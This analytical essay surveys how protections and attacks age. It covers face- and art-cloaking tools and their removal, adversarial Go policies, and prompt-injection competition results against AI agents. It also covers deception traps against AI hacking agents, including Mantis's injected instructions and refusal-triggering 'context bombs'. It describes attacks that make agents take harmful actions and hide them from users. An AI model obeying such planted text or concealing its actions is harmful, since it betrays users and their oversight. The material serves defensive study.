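Fawkes, a free program from 2020, protects people from facial recognition. A recognition system converts each labeled photograph into a list of numbers, and identifies a new face by finding the stored photograph with the closest list. Fawkes slightly changes a photograph's pixels before the user posts it, so that the system stores misleading numbers under the user's name. When a camera later photographs the user's unaltered face, the closest match should be somebody else. Fawkes chooses the changes by testing them against existing recognition models, and relies on other models making the same mistake.

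Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that no tool of this kind can work for long. They described the contest as a game in rounds. In each round, users post altered pictures, and a company trains a model on all the pictures it has collected so far. If the company later finds a method that resists the patterns of an earlier round, it can train on that round's pictures alone and recognize the users from then on. A person's face changes slowly, so old pictures remain useful for years. To stay protected, a user therefore needs a pattern that withstands every later model.

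These odds get worse with time. If each new generation of models had a 20 percent chance of defeating a given pattern, the pattern would have about an 11 percent chance of surviving ten generations. British factories could cut new strips of chaff when German radars changed wavelength, but a better version of Fawkes cannot protect pictures that companies have already copied.

The experiments used about 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. Against an ordinary recognition model, the tools worked well. The model misidentified 8 percent of test pictures of unprotected people, and 55 to 77 percent for people who had altered theirs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then defeated the tools in both of the ways a model can lose a flaw:

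- For dedicated training, they ran the public tools on known faces and taught a model to give the altered and unaltered versions similar numbers. The model's error rate for protected users fell to that of the average user. Another model learned to spot altered pictures and caught 99.8 percent of them.
- For general progress, they only switched to newer models that nobody had trained against the tools. An updated Fawkes, released in April 2021, caused errors in every case against the model it targeted. It failed against MagFace, a recognition method published the month before.

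Updating Fawkes did not protect earlier users. When half of a person's pictures carried the old Fawkes pattern and half the new one, the targeted model's error rate was only 6 percent. Even one unaltered picture online greatly weakened the protection. The test was easier for the company than real life in some respects, since only one person at a time was using the tool and the faces were neatly aligned. But it was harder in another, because it counted only the top match, while a real company can accept a list of 50 likely ones.

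The newer models that resisted Fawkes were not all better at ordinary recognition, so a company might hesitate to switch. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues got around this by running the most accurate model first and using the resistant one only when the first had low confidence, which happened with fewer than 2 percent of ordinary pictures.

Artists use similar tools to keep image generators from copying their work. Glaze, released in 2023, shifts the features that a model extracts from a painting toward another artist's style. Nightshade corrupts training, so that a model learning from altered pictures of dogs begins to associate the word "dog" with, for example, cats. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that such a system faces an inherent challenge of being "future-proof". According to *GLEAN* (2024), the developers released an update after researchers found ways to remove Glaze's pattern. The update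 could protect only pictures that had not yet been copied.

When the University of Cambridge announced research that defeats both tools, it said they had been downloaded almost nine million times. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which relies on the tools being public. The researchers ran the tools on ordinary pictures to get altered and unaltered versions to compare, then trained a model to reconstruct the added pattern. When the model finds a pattern in a new picture, it subtracts it. It detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) examines why this is possible. The patterns are faint to the eye but regular, and they closely follow the content of the picture, so a model can learn to detect them.

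LightShed required dedicated training. Within a year, ordinary image-editing models could do similar work when told to "denoise" a picture. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tried this on six kinds of protection. One of them, UnGANable, stops face-swapping software from reproducing a person's identity. It worked on every picture in the test until Stable Diffusion 3 cleaned them, after which the software recovered the identity in 78 percent of cases. Pleimling and colleagues concluded that newer and larger models remove protection better. Their results mostly support this for newer models, but the evidence on size is less clear, since Stable Diffusion 3, with 2 billion parameters, slightly outperformed FLUX, with 12 billion. Blurring the pictures was enough to let the software recover 63 percent of the identities, so this protection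 was already weak before modern models.

They also included the cleaning model in the process that creates the pattern, to try to make a protection that could survive their method. The model still removed the new pattern easily.

*Nightshade* (2023) argues that the tool would still be useful if companies could detect its altered pictures, because a company that filters them out has stopped training on them, which is what the artist wanted. This benefit lasts only as long as discarding a picture is easier than cleaning it. LightShed and the image editors have made cleaning easy, though a company that collects billions of pictures might still prefer to discard the altered ones.

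### Go programs and fresh attacks

Someone who posts a picture to deceive a model has to make it before that model exists. Some deceivers can instead choose their trick after the model is fixed, which gives them a much better chance of success. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones.

Go programs have been far stronger than any person for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent solely to beat one such program, KataGo. The opponent played badly by normal standards but drew KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group. It then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

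KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the retrained program. It never lost to the original opponent, but it did lose to new opponents that they trained against it. They then tried a more thorough defense with nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained a new opponent against KataGo. The table gives the results of new attacks on both defended versions. A program's search is the number of positions it examines per move, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64.

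| Defended program | New opponent | KataGo's search | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | tricks KataGo into giving away two stones, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | long ring | 512 | 81% |

Training these opponents took a small share of the computing power the defenders had used, less than 5 percent for the last one in the table and 26 percent for the one above it. The long-ring opponent still needed about 500 days of work by one graphics processor to win 60 percent of games at a search of 256, and the computing power needed for training rose in step with the search. The defenders' training against rings also seems to have helped somewhat. The original opponent had won 97 percent of games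 against an undefended KataGo at a search of 4,096, and none of the new ones did as well at that level or above.

Tseng and colleagues also rebuilt the program on a different kind of neural network, the transformer, and the ring still beat it. They suspect the cause is how these programs learn. KataGo trains by playing against copies of itself, and nothing leads those copies to play the strange moves that produce a ring. A person needs only a short explanation to defend against rings, but the program seems to learn each shape of ring separately and fails when the shape changes. No defense published since then appears to have solved the problem.

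If great skill removed this kind of flaw, it should have done so in Go, where the rules permit only a limited number of moves and the program was already far better than people. However, the opponents could play as many practice games as they liked against a program that did not change, an advantage that a deceiver in the field may not have.

### Adversarial images after a decade

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misreads it but a person usually does not. Researchers have studied adversarial images since 2013, and two of their findings seem at first to contradict each other.

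Old adversarial images stop working on much newer models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered pictures to fool four leading image classifiers of 2015, then tested them on later models. The altered pictures fooled models from the same period but had almost no effect on much later ones, even though nobody had trained those models to resist them.

Newly designed adversarial images still fool AI models. CLIP, a later OpenAI model that resisted the face-cloaking tools, remained vulnerable to patterns designed for it. In 2026 Salman and Bicakci cut a CAPTCHA-solving detector's accuracy from 83 percent to zero by changing pixel brightness by at most 4 steps on a 255-step scale, which a person would hardly notice.

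Scale alone therefore stops particular patterns from working but does not make a model immune to new ones. A pattern exploits details of how certain models process a picture, and later models process pictures differently. Those models have exploitable details too, and a deceiver who can examine a model or experiment on it can find them.

Dedicated training removes particular patterns faster. Salman and Bicakci simulated a year in which a website altered its pictures each month to defeat the latest version of a solver's detector. The solver also had a slower general model, which still labeled 75 percent of the altered pictures correctly because the website had not designed them to defeat it. Training on those labels brought the detector back to 65 percent accuracy in the first test (correct labels would have brought it to 71). The detector recovered every month without human help. Labels from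 a general model that was right only about 70 percent of the time worked as well as perfect labels would have, because the mistakes made the detector harder for the website to copy.

The simulation assumed one change a month. A website that changed its pictures every hour might stay ahead of the solver if it could keep learning enough about the detector. That would be harder if the solver kept its detector secret, since the first collapse depended on the detector being public. The same considerations apply to patterns that soldiers paint on vehicles, though these take longer to replace.

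### Obedience to planted instructions

Developers already train their models to resist prompt injection, a technique defenders can also use against hacking agents. Competitions and benchmarks give some indication of how well this training has worked.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition to attack agents built on 13 leading models. In each scenario, an agent did an ordinary task, such as checking a user's inbox, and the participant could write one part of what it read, such as a marketing email. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave it out of its final answer to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and roughly 3 percent succeeded.

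The organizers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, including some that had not been in the competition. The table shows both results for four models.

| Model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate of reused attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | did not take part | 16% |

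The drop from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro suggests that Google made a large improvement in one generation, but the comparison favors the newer model because participants had developed some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the drop may be due to old attacks working less well on new models, as with adversarial images.

General ability explains little of the variation in attack success rates. The organizers compared these rates with each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to fool, but a link that weak among only 13 models could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on GPQA, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The model's developer mattered more. The Claude and GPT models were generally the most resistant, which Dziemian and colleagues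 attributed mainly to how the developers trained them.

Among three Claude models, the stronger ones resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 1.3 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent on Opus 4.5. The three probably had similar safety training, so greater ability may help a model use that training. Training against prompt injection does not guarantee a good result, however. Meta trained its SecAlign model specifically to resist prompt injection, but SecAlign was still in a group of openly available models that were generally easier to fool.

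Newer measurements do not show the problem disappearing. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, planted instructions succeeded in 19.6 percent of runs on average across model families. The benchmark used different tasks and attacks from the competition, so the higher figure does not mean that models got worse. Resistance can also fall between versions. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested a related weakness, users talking a model into forbidden answers. The success rate fell from 5.8 percent on Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.7 percent on Fable 5, then rose to 8.2 percent on the next update.

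The 0.5 percent success rate against Opus 4.5 averages over very different scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario. If the chance of success had been 0.5 percent for every attempt, only about seven scenarios should have had no successes. But 24 had none, so all the successes came from the other 13.

A deceiver who can practice on the model can look for those situations. When the organizers reran attacks that had worked on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Attacks that beat the most resistant model, Opus 4.5, also worked best on the others. These 44 attacks succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the model, whereas attacks developed on the weakest models almost never worked on Opus. Someone who plants text without knowing which model will read it is therefore better off testing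 it on the most resistant model available.

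## Traps that steer a hacking agent

Training a model to ignore planted instructions does not protect it against other kinds of traps. A defender can also plant false facts, such as a note that a server has no known weaknesses, or build a fake machine for the agent to explore. Researchers have tested such traps against hacking agents since 2024, and in the first tests the traps stopped nearly every attack. In 2026 one team set 13 traps of the same general kinds against newer models, and the agents broke into as many targets as they had without the traps. In October 2026 Tracebit, which sells traps, reported that a set of nine had cut attackers' successes by 91 percent.

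### Mantis

Mantis, a system Pasquini and colleagues published in 2024, exploits agents' preference for easy openings by running fake services with textbook flaws. These include a file server that lets anyone log in and a login page that displays a database error, a sign that a visitor could get in by typing a database command into the form.

Mantis sends its hidden instruction only after the agent has broken into the fake service. The break-in confirms that the visitor is an attacker, because an honest visitor has no reason to break in. Pasquini and colleagues also found agents easier to steer once the agents had made some progress. Their instruction tells the agent that it has nearly succeeded and gives it one more step, which worked better than ordering it to ignore its previous instructions.

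The extra step can lead the agent into a second fake server whose folders never end. Whenever the agent opens a folder, Mantis creates new ones inside it, with names that suggest backups or passwords. In the tests, the agents kept going deeper and none turned back. Mantis can also list thousands of folders at each level, which makes the attack more expensive because the operator pays for all the text the model reads. In the more aggressive version, the agent opens its own machine to the defender. A careful attacker can limit the damage by running the agent in a sealed-off environment, and hacking back also raises legal problems for the defender.

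Pasquini and colleagues tested three agent programs, mostly running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice machines that their supplier rates "very easy". Mantis cut the agents' success rate from 89 percent of runs to fewer than 3 percent, and it trapped the agent or took over its machine in about 95 percent. Mantis failed mostly when an agent could not break into the fake login page and turned to the real service.

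The Mantis tests used easy machines because an easy real opening competes hardest with a decoy. That is a fair argument, but the agent's limits also forced the choice. The agent failed every time on two harder machines, even without Mantis, so the tests don't show how Mantis would do against an agent skilled enough to break into a well-protected machine.

### Cloak, Honey, Trap

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) collects 15 techniques and presents CHeaT, a tool that plants them in files, logs and web pages. Only one of the 15 needs prompt injection, and 11 rely on misinformation. Some hide real information, for example with special characters that scramble a version number for a model but not for a person. Others lure the agent toward a well-known vulnerability that the machine does not have, or send it in circles through files that refer to one another. Agents tended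 to follow one lead to its end before trying another. PentestGPT, a program that uses a language model to plan intrusions, consistently went down through 250 nested folders because the top one had a promising name.

The first experiment measured the techniques one at a time. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues placed each of 249 pieces of misleading text in 17 kinds of location, for 4,233 combinations, and showed them to three agent programs running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The traps worked 55 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model. But a misinformation trap counted as working if the agent copied the false claim into its notes, and an agent that does this can still break in.

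In the second experiment, PentestGPT, using GPT-4o, ran complete attacks on 11 practice machines with ten traps on each. It never found a way in during 33 runs with the traps. Without them, it found a way into eight of the 11 machines, so the traps could have made a difference only on those eight.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then described the traps to GPT-4o in its instructions. The traps' success rate fell from 84 percent to 1 percent, but the model also mistook 94 percent of harmless text for traps. Combining several methods lowered the success rate to 14 percent while rejecting 25 percent of harmless text. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues added that even at 14 percent per trap, ten traps would catch 78 percent of agents, which assumes that each trap's chance of success is independent. They attributed the weaknesses to the way language models are built and expected them to persist in future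 models.

### The 2026 retest

Wang and colleagues tested that forecast while evaluating their own system, AgentSnare. They drew 15 web applications with critical flaws at random from CVE-Bench, a collection of real vulnerabilities packaged as targets. They attacked these with a newer version of PentestGPT running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3, which gave 60 pairs of model and target. Each pair had three attempts of up to 200 tool calls (single actions such as sending a request), and they counted the target as exploited if any attempt succeeded.

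The agents exploited 29 of the 60 without a defense. With 13 traps in place at once, covering all six of the tactics in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, they again exploited 29, and the count for each model was the same too. Eight of the traps drew no reaction in the agents' actions, and the other five cost one or two extra actions before the agent went back to work. Wang and colleagues read the agents' records and sorted the failures by cause:

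- Six traps did not fit what the agent was trying at the time. An agent testing one flaw had no use for claims about an unrelated one, and it also ignored planted instructions.
- Five were cheap to check. One trap claimed that the machine had a user with a weak password. The agent looked at the list of accounts, found no such user and dropped the idea.
- Two lost out to stronger evidence about the real target. Where special characters scrambled a version number, the agent worked out the right number and carried on with an exploit that it had already verified.

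If each trap had stopped an agent 55 percent of the time, an agent would have had about one chance in 32,000 of getting past all 13. Two things probably explain the gap between that figure and the actual result. First, the 2025 test mostly counted cases where an agent noted down a false claim, and doing so may seldom stop an attack. Second, newer models check claims that GPT-4o accepted, which would make this kind of credulity a fixable flaw that general progress has largely removed.

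The retest omitted the part of Mantis that Pasquini and colleagues thought mattered most. Mantis delivers its instruction only after the agent has broken into a fake service. Wang and colleagues used no fake service and planted the traps in web-page comments and other text that the agent's tools return. GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3 exploited only five of their 30 targets even without a defense, so the traps had almost nothing to prevent. The evidence therefore comes mainly from Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3, which exploited 24 of 30 targets both with and without the traps.

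### A decoy that grows during the attack

AgentSnare tries to avoid all three causes of failure by giving the agent discoveries that fit its current aim, hold up when checked and lead to further steps. A program in front of the real application adds references to a maintenance login in places where intruders routinely look, such as page comments and the file that lists pages search engines should skip. The login needs no password and gives access to a fake machine.

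As the agent explores, AgentSnare's small language model proposes new files, and a second program rejects any that contradict its record of what the fake machine has already revealed. Each discovery must also follow from the current one, so a configuration file may reveal a database password but not an unrelated way to become administrator. If a proposal fails these checks, the agent gets an ordinary error message. Once a file exists, the second program handles every later command on it without the model, so its contents don't change between reads.

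Wang and colleagues trained the small model on simulated attacks. A larger model proposed three decoys for each move the attacker made. The simulation then sampled four possible next moves for each decoy, and the decoy that kept the attacker inside most often became a training example. They compared the trained model with the static traps and two other decoys: Cowrie, a fake machine with fixed contents, and HoneyLLMd, which uses a commercial model to write its replies.

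| Defense | Share of tool calls spent on the decoy | Targets exploited, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 29 |
| 13 static traps | | 29 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 0 |

Even Cowrie, a fake machine that answers the agent's commands but whose contents never change, prevented ten of the 29 exploits. It did better than 13 pieces of planted text, which suggests that Mantis might have done better in the retest if its fake services had been running.

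A further experiment tested how much the record of facts contributes. Without a defense, the attacker, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, exploited six of the 15 applications. It exploited four when GPT-6 Luna, a much larger model than AgentSnare's own, wrote the decoy's replies turn by turn with no record. Adding the record reduced this to one, and with both the record and AgentSnare's small trained model, the attacker exploited none. Each difference is only a few applications, but the results fit the finding that agents drop traps that fail a quick check.

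AgentSnare leaves the real flaw open, and the agents kept sending some of their calls to the real application. None of the 180 attempts got through, probably partly because each ended after 200 calls, so a decoy that absorbed half of them left only about 100 for the real target. The agents also often thought they had finished, which probably contributed. Of their 724 claims to have completed the task, 648 rested on evidence from the fake machine. An operator who checked the stolen data, or who let the agent run ten times as long, might have got a different result.

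Warning the agent about honeypots made little difference to the share of its calls that the trap absorbed. AgentSnare absorbed 39.6 percent of calls from Rouxii, which looks for signs of a honeypot, and 37.7 percent from an unwarned agent using the same model, GPT-5.4. Rouxii was more careful about its claims, with 77.6 percent resting on fake evidence, compared with 96.5 percent for the unwarned agent. Rouxii exploited none of the 15 targets when they were defended, but this is weak evidence that the trap stopped it, because it had exploited only three when they were undefended.

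### AgentTrap and the shadow copy

A similar idea had a much smaller effect in a different test. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) placed a fake entry point beside a real, vulnerable one in a single web application. A language model adapted the fake entry point's responses to what the agent had tried. If the agent kept pursuing it, the fake entry point requested an API key, the secret code that gives the agent's operator access to a paid AI model.

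Tests of AgentTrap used eight publicly available agents, each run three times with each of two models. The agents broke into the real entry point in 46 of 48 runs without a defense, 44 with a fake entry point that always gave the same reply, and 38 with AgentTrap. The agents gave up a key in nine runs.

AgentTrap helped mostly against weaker attackers. Five of the eight break-ins it prevented involved two agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek models in the test. Agents using Claude models broke in 17 times out of 18 without a defense and 16 times with it. With only three runs per pairing, a difference of one run is too small to be meaningful, but the Claude models also identified the request for a key as an attempt to steal it and refused. Another agent, Strix, could not have given up its key because its attack tools run in a separate environment that has no access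 to the key. Other developers could use the same arrangement to stop their agents from handing over keys, without making them worse at hacking.

AgentSnare and AgentTrap leave the real target open, so their traps have to compete with it. The shadow-copy system that Roh and colleagues published in November 2026 moves confirmed attackers to the copy, which cuts them off from the real target. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code, predicts where intruders will probe and plans lures around those places. During an attack, ordinary fixed code takes over. It treats visitors as attackers if they open a lure, use a fake password or send something that looks like an attack to one of the places the model predicted.

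With Claude Opus 4.8 as the attacker, the static version of this defense cut break-ins from 26 of 40 applications to five. This test favored the defense, because the same model planned it and Roh and colleagues developed it on the same 40 applications. The ARTEX attack framework, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, broke into 35 applications across 58 valid runs without the defense and none across 51 valid runs with it. On the 40 original applications, the defense typically identified ARTEX after six requests, or about 27 seconds.

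ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 defended tasks, whereas Opus 4.8 never submitted one in 80 defended runs. Opus still reached the real application in only a few cases, because touching a trap once was enough to move it to the copy, whatever it concluded afterward. An agent that does not know where a flaw is has to try things to find out, and that need is much closer to unavoidable than believing a planted note. A better attacker can reduce its exposure by guessing right sooner. In two of the 31 valid ARTEX runs on the original applications, the framework attacked the real application before the defense had identified the attacker, though none of the attacks succeeded.

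The weaker part of the defense is its ability to recognize a returning attacker, which Roh and colleagues call their most exposed assumption. In the experiment, all of an attacker's requests arrived through one connection, so the system never had to work out which requests came from the same attacker. On the internet, it would treat an attacker who switched network addresses as a new visitor. Roh and colleagues also ran each attack only once per condition, and no break-ins in 51 runs is consistent with a true break-in rate of up to 7 percent.

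### Traps that set off a model's safeguards

In July 2026 Tracebit published a trap that exploits AI safety measures rather than errors in an agent's reasoning. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous subjects, and companies that run models for customers add their own filters. A defender can plant a short passage on such a subject, and an agent that reads it may refuse to continue, or the company's filter may cut it off. Tracebit notes that criminals had the idea first. In 2025 security companies found strings in malicious software meant to make AI inspection tools refuse to examine it.

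Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes 152 attack runs by five models in an Amazon cloud account of about 300 resources. The trap was one fake secret containing a passage meant to make the model stop. Agents gained full administrator rights in 57 percent of runs without the passage and 5 percent with it. Passages on sensitive biology stopped the two Western models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Passages in Chinese on politically sensitive topics worked best on Chinese models that ran on their makers' own services. Most of the passages Tracebit tried failed. A passage that stops a model by itself often has no effect after the model has read tens of thousands of words of other material.

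Most traps work less well on stronger models, but the strongest model did worst against this one. Opus 4.8 gained administrator rights in 93 percent of runs without the trap and in none with it. Kimi K2.6, the weakest at gaining those rights, was the least affected. This pattern makes sense if developers put stricter safeguards on more capable models. If they keep doing so, a trap like this could become more effective against the newest commercial models.

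The attacker can escape by using a model without safeguards. Some people modify open models to remove their refusals, and Tracebit had not tested any of those. An attacker can also run an open model privately, which avoids the filters on the maker's service. Tracebit concedes this, and also that an attacker who expects the trap can strip out the text before the model reads it. The fake secret still raises an alarm when the agent opens it.

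An attacker can avoid refusals by using a model without safeguards, since hacking does not require a model that declines to discuss biology. The switch weakens the attacker only if the best model without safeguards is worse at hacking than the best one with them. If a downloaded model is good enough for the job, a trap that triggers refusals does little to stop the attacker who uses it.

### Nine traps in one cloud account

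Tracebit's October study expanded the approach to nine traps, tested in 773 runs by seven models. Each agent started with few permissions in an Amazon cloud account and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. The undefended version already contained ordinary canary credentials. The traps included the staged decryption that had slowed GLM, a recovery service that made agents wait and retry, and a lure that encouraged agents to disclose what they had access to.

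With all nine traps in place, the average number of objectives reached per run fell 91 percent, from 2.48 to 0.23. Agents reached at least one objective in 13 of 70 runs, compared with 70 of 71 without the traps. The model cost per objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10, including spending on runs that reached none.

On the weaker models, one trap produced much of this effect by itself. Tracebit planted a fake security report that labeled the real targets as canaries. On GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, the number of runs that reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to two of 40. Some agents accepted the warning and stopped early, even though exploitable targets remained.

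GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, reached at least one objective in eight of ten runs with all nine traps in place. Opus did so in three of ten runs and GLM in two of ten, and the other four models never did. Astra achieved about 11 of the roughly 16 objectives that all seven models reached in the defended runs, an average of 1.1 per run. Attackers can choose the best model, so Astra's result is a better guide to future attacks than the 91 percent average. Tracebit also found more capable models harder to deceive.

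The traps still lengthened Astra's average run from nine minutes to 81 and raised its spending from $5.55 to $21.77. The extra spending would not bother many attackers. The extra time may matter more, though some of it came after the agent had reached an objective. Five minutes into an attack, agents had reached an objective in 41 of 71 undefended runs and in none of the 70 defended ones.

Tracebit has an obvious interest in these numbers, and it tested each model about ten times per condition in a single environment. But it excluded refusals and technical failures instead of counting them as successful defenses, and it published the result least favorable to it.

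### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, so the table should not be read as a ranking.

| Defense | Target | Attacker success, undefended | Attacker success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis, 2024 | 3 very easy machines | 89% of runs | under 3% |
| CHeaT, 2025 | 11 practice machines | way in found in 19 of 33 runs | 0 of 33 |
| 13 static traps, 2026 | 15 web applications | 29 of 60 pairs | 29 of 60 |
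| AgentSnare, 2026 | the same 15 | 29 of 60 pairs | 0 of 60 |
| AgentTrap, 2026 | 1 web application | 46 of 48 runs | 38 of 48 |
| Shadow copy, Opus 4.8 | 40 web applications | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Shadow copy, ARTEX | 60 web applications | 35 of 58 runs | 0 of 51 |
| Tracebit, refusal trap | cloud account | 91% completed an attack path | 15% |
| Tracebit, nine traps | cloud account | 70 of 71 runs | 13 of 70 |

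The results conflict most sharply between Wang and colleagues' static traps, which had no effect, and Tracebit's, which are also mostly fixed in advance but greatly reduced successful attacks. Better models cannot explain the difference, because both studies tested GLM-5.3. It exploited 11 of Wang and colleagues' 15 web applications with or without their 13 traps, but in Tracebit's cloud account, nine traps cut its successful runs from ten out of ten to two out of ten.

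The environment explains part of the difference. A web application with one serious flaw gives the agent quick and reliable feedback, since an exploit either works or fails, so the agent has less reason to rely on a planted note. An agent inside a cloud account has hundreds of things it could try and must choose among them largely from names and documents. A report on which resources are canaries helps it choose, and the report is risky to check because testing a suspected canary may set off an alarm. The fake report thus avoids the three causes of failure that Wang and colleagues found. In its July tests, Tracebit had told the agents to be stealthy where possible, which gave them another reason to leave supposed canaries alone. An agent that did not mind being noticed could try everything.

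Placement also matters. The traps that failed were text outside the agent's path, such as in page comments. By contrast, Mantis waits until the agent has committed to a fake service, AgentSnare moves the agent to a fake machine, and Tracebit put its refusal trap inside a secret that an intruder would want to read. The one clear exception is AgentTrap, which also had an interactive decoy but achieved little against the stronger models. The real vulnerability in its test was easy to exploit, with agents succeeding 96 percent of the time when there was no defense, so an agent that spent a while on the decoy could still go on to exploit it.

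The difference in how successes were counted explains more of the gap than it seems to. Wang and colleagues gave each attacker three attempts and counted any success. If Tracebit had counted that way, and if attempts were independent, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten would have succeeded 66 percent of the time, and Astra more than 99 percent. Even if a trap stops half of all attempts, an attacker with three independent tries would get past it seven times in eight. The counting method doesn't explain why the 13 static traps failed, since they barely changed what the agents did, but it makes Tracebit's traps look much less effective against an attacker who can start over.

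All of these tests also limited the length of the attack. Tracebit allowed two hours, Wang and colleagues 200 tool calls, and Roh and colleagues up to 25 minutes in the ARTEX runs. An attack that is only delayed past the limit is counted as prevented. Real intruders can often come back the next day, unless the defender has used the delay to remove them or repair the flaw.

None of the tests includes a hardened-only condition like Ghifiardi's, so they don't measure how much the deception adds to an ordinary defense. Roh and colleagues' system has to identify the attacker before moving it to a copy of the application, but they did not test the obvious alternative of refusing the attacker's requests once the system has identified it. Refusing might have protected the applications just as well, without the defender having to run the copies.

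## Decoys as alarms

In Ghifiardi's experiment, the canary prevented no more thefts than hardening alone, but it usually exposed the agent. An alarm may be easier to keep effective as attackers improve than a trap meant to turn them away. A misleading decoy has to change what the agent does to the real target, while an alarm only requires the agent to touch the decoy once, even if the agent recognizes the trap a second later.

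How long alarms stay useful therefore depends on how often agents touch decoys, and on whether anyone except attackers touches them.

### What a canary adds to a repaired system

Ghifiardi arrived at this design after an earlier one failed. The first version placed two decoys beside the real weakness: a backup file containing a fake key, and an old internal service that, in one variant, kept producing new leads for as long as an agent followed them. In both variants, a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored the decoys, read the genuine key from the leaking page and exported the records within six requests. These were single sessions, too few to estimate rates reliably. The decoys failed because an agent with a working route has no need to explore, and decoys off that route don't raise an alarm.

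The second version put the canary where the leaked key had been. The attacker was a smaller model with 4 billion parameters. Its instructions gave it the addresses it needed, so the test measured whether it would use a key it found, not whether it could find one. In the one session where the canary failed to expose it, the model sent a credential the service did not recognize, then kept requesting a nonexistent page until its turns ran out, apparently more from confusion than caution.

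Ghifiardi concluded that hardening, rather than the canary, prevented theft. But 20 sessions without a theft are consistent with a true theft rate of up to 16 percent, and the canary could have had a small preventive effect that the test was too small to detect. The service also had a single weakness, which its owner knew about and closed. Real networks usually have weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Hardening cannot remove those, but a canary placed behind one could still expose an agent that came through it.

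An alarm also needs a response. In a trial on Google Cloud, Ghifiardi gave the attacking client a valid key so that only an alarm could stop it. The client logged in to a honeypot, and within 303 milliseconds the service was refusing its requests. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. In another trial, three agents on a team lost access 39 to 59 seconds after receiving a fake key, while their teammates kept access. Cutting off one client at a time protects bystanders, but a team of attackers loses only the members that touch a decoy.

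### Bait in a questionnaire

The largest dataset on whether models take bait comes from Horizon3.ai's questionnaire study, in which a model called passwords.txt a honeypot and marked it for attack anyway. The questions come from Kahlhofer and colleagues' *Honeyquest* (2024), a tool for testing decoys on people without building the decoys. It presents 25 deception techniques, 13 from earlier research and 12 new, as the kind of text an intruder would read. Participants mark the lines they would attack and the lines they think are traps. Forty-seven people, including some security professionals, answered the original version.

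According to *Hacking the Hackers*, the 21 models gave 10,962 answers to 174 of these questions, or three per question from each model. The table shows the share of encounters in which models and people marked the bait for attack.

| Where the bait was | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| File listings | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings files | 87% | 54% |
| Web server replies | 84% | 36% |
| Requests sent to a web server | 70% | 30% |
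| Overall | 78.5% | 37% |

The models also marked more of the real weaknesses, 77.6 percent against 44 percent for people. The models marked bait and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, and people were only slightly better at telling them apart. Much of the gap between models and people may come from the models marking more of everything.

The models attacked 73 percent of the traps they suspected and marked only 20 percent of them as something to avoid. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98 percent of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in only 10 percent, yet they took similar shares of the bait, 73 and 68 percent. Across the 21 models, the rank correlation between recognizing traps and avoiding them was 0.08, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5, so the study rules out a strong link but not a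 moderate one.

The company's examples suggest that "recognized" covers several things. Kimi K2.5 flagged two decoy lines, then attacked a third that it took to be real. Claude Opus 4.7 took a risk on an implausibly old version number, writing that it might belong to a honeypot but was "worth probing". Neither model attacked something it was sure was a decoy. If the 73 percent includes many cases like these, the gap between recognition and action is narrower than it looks.

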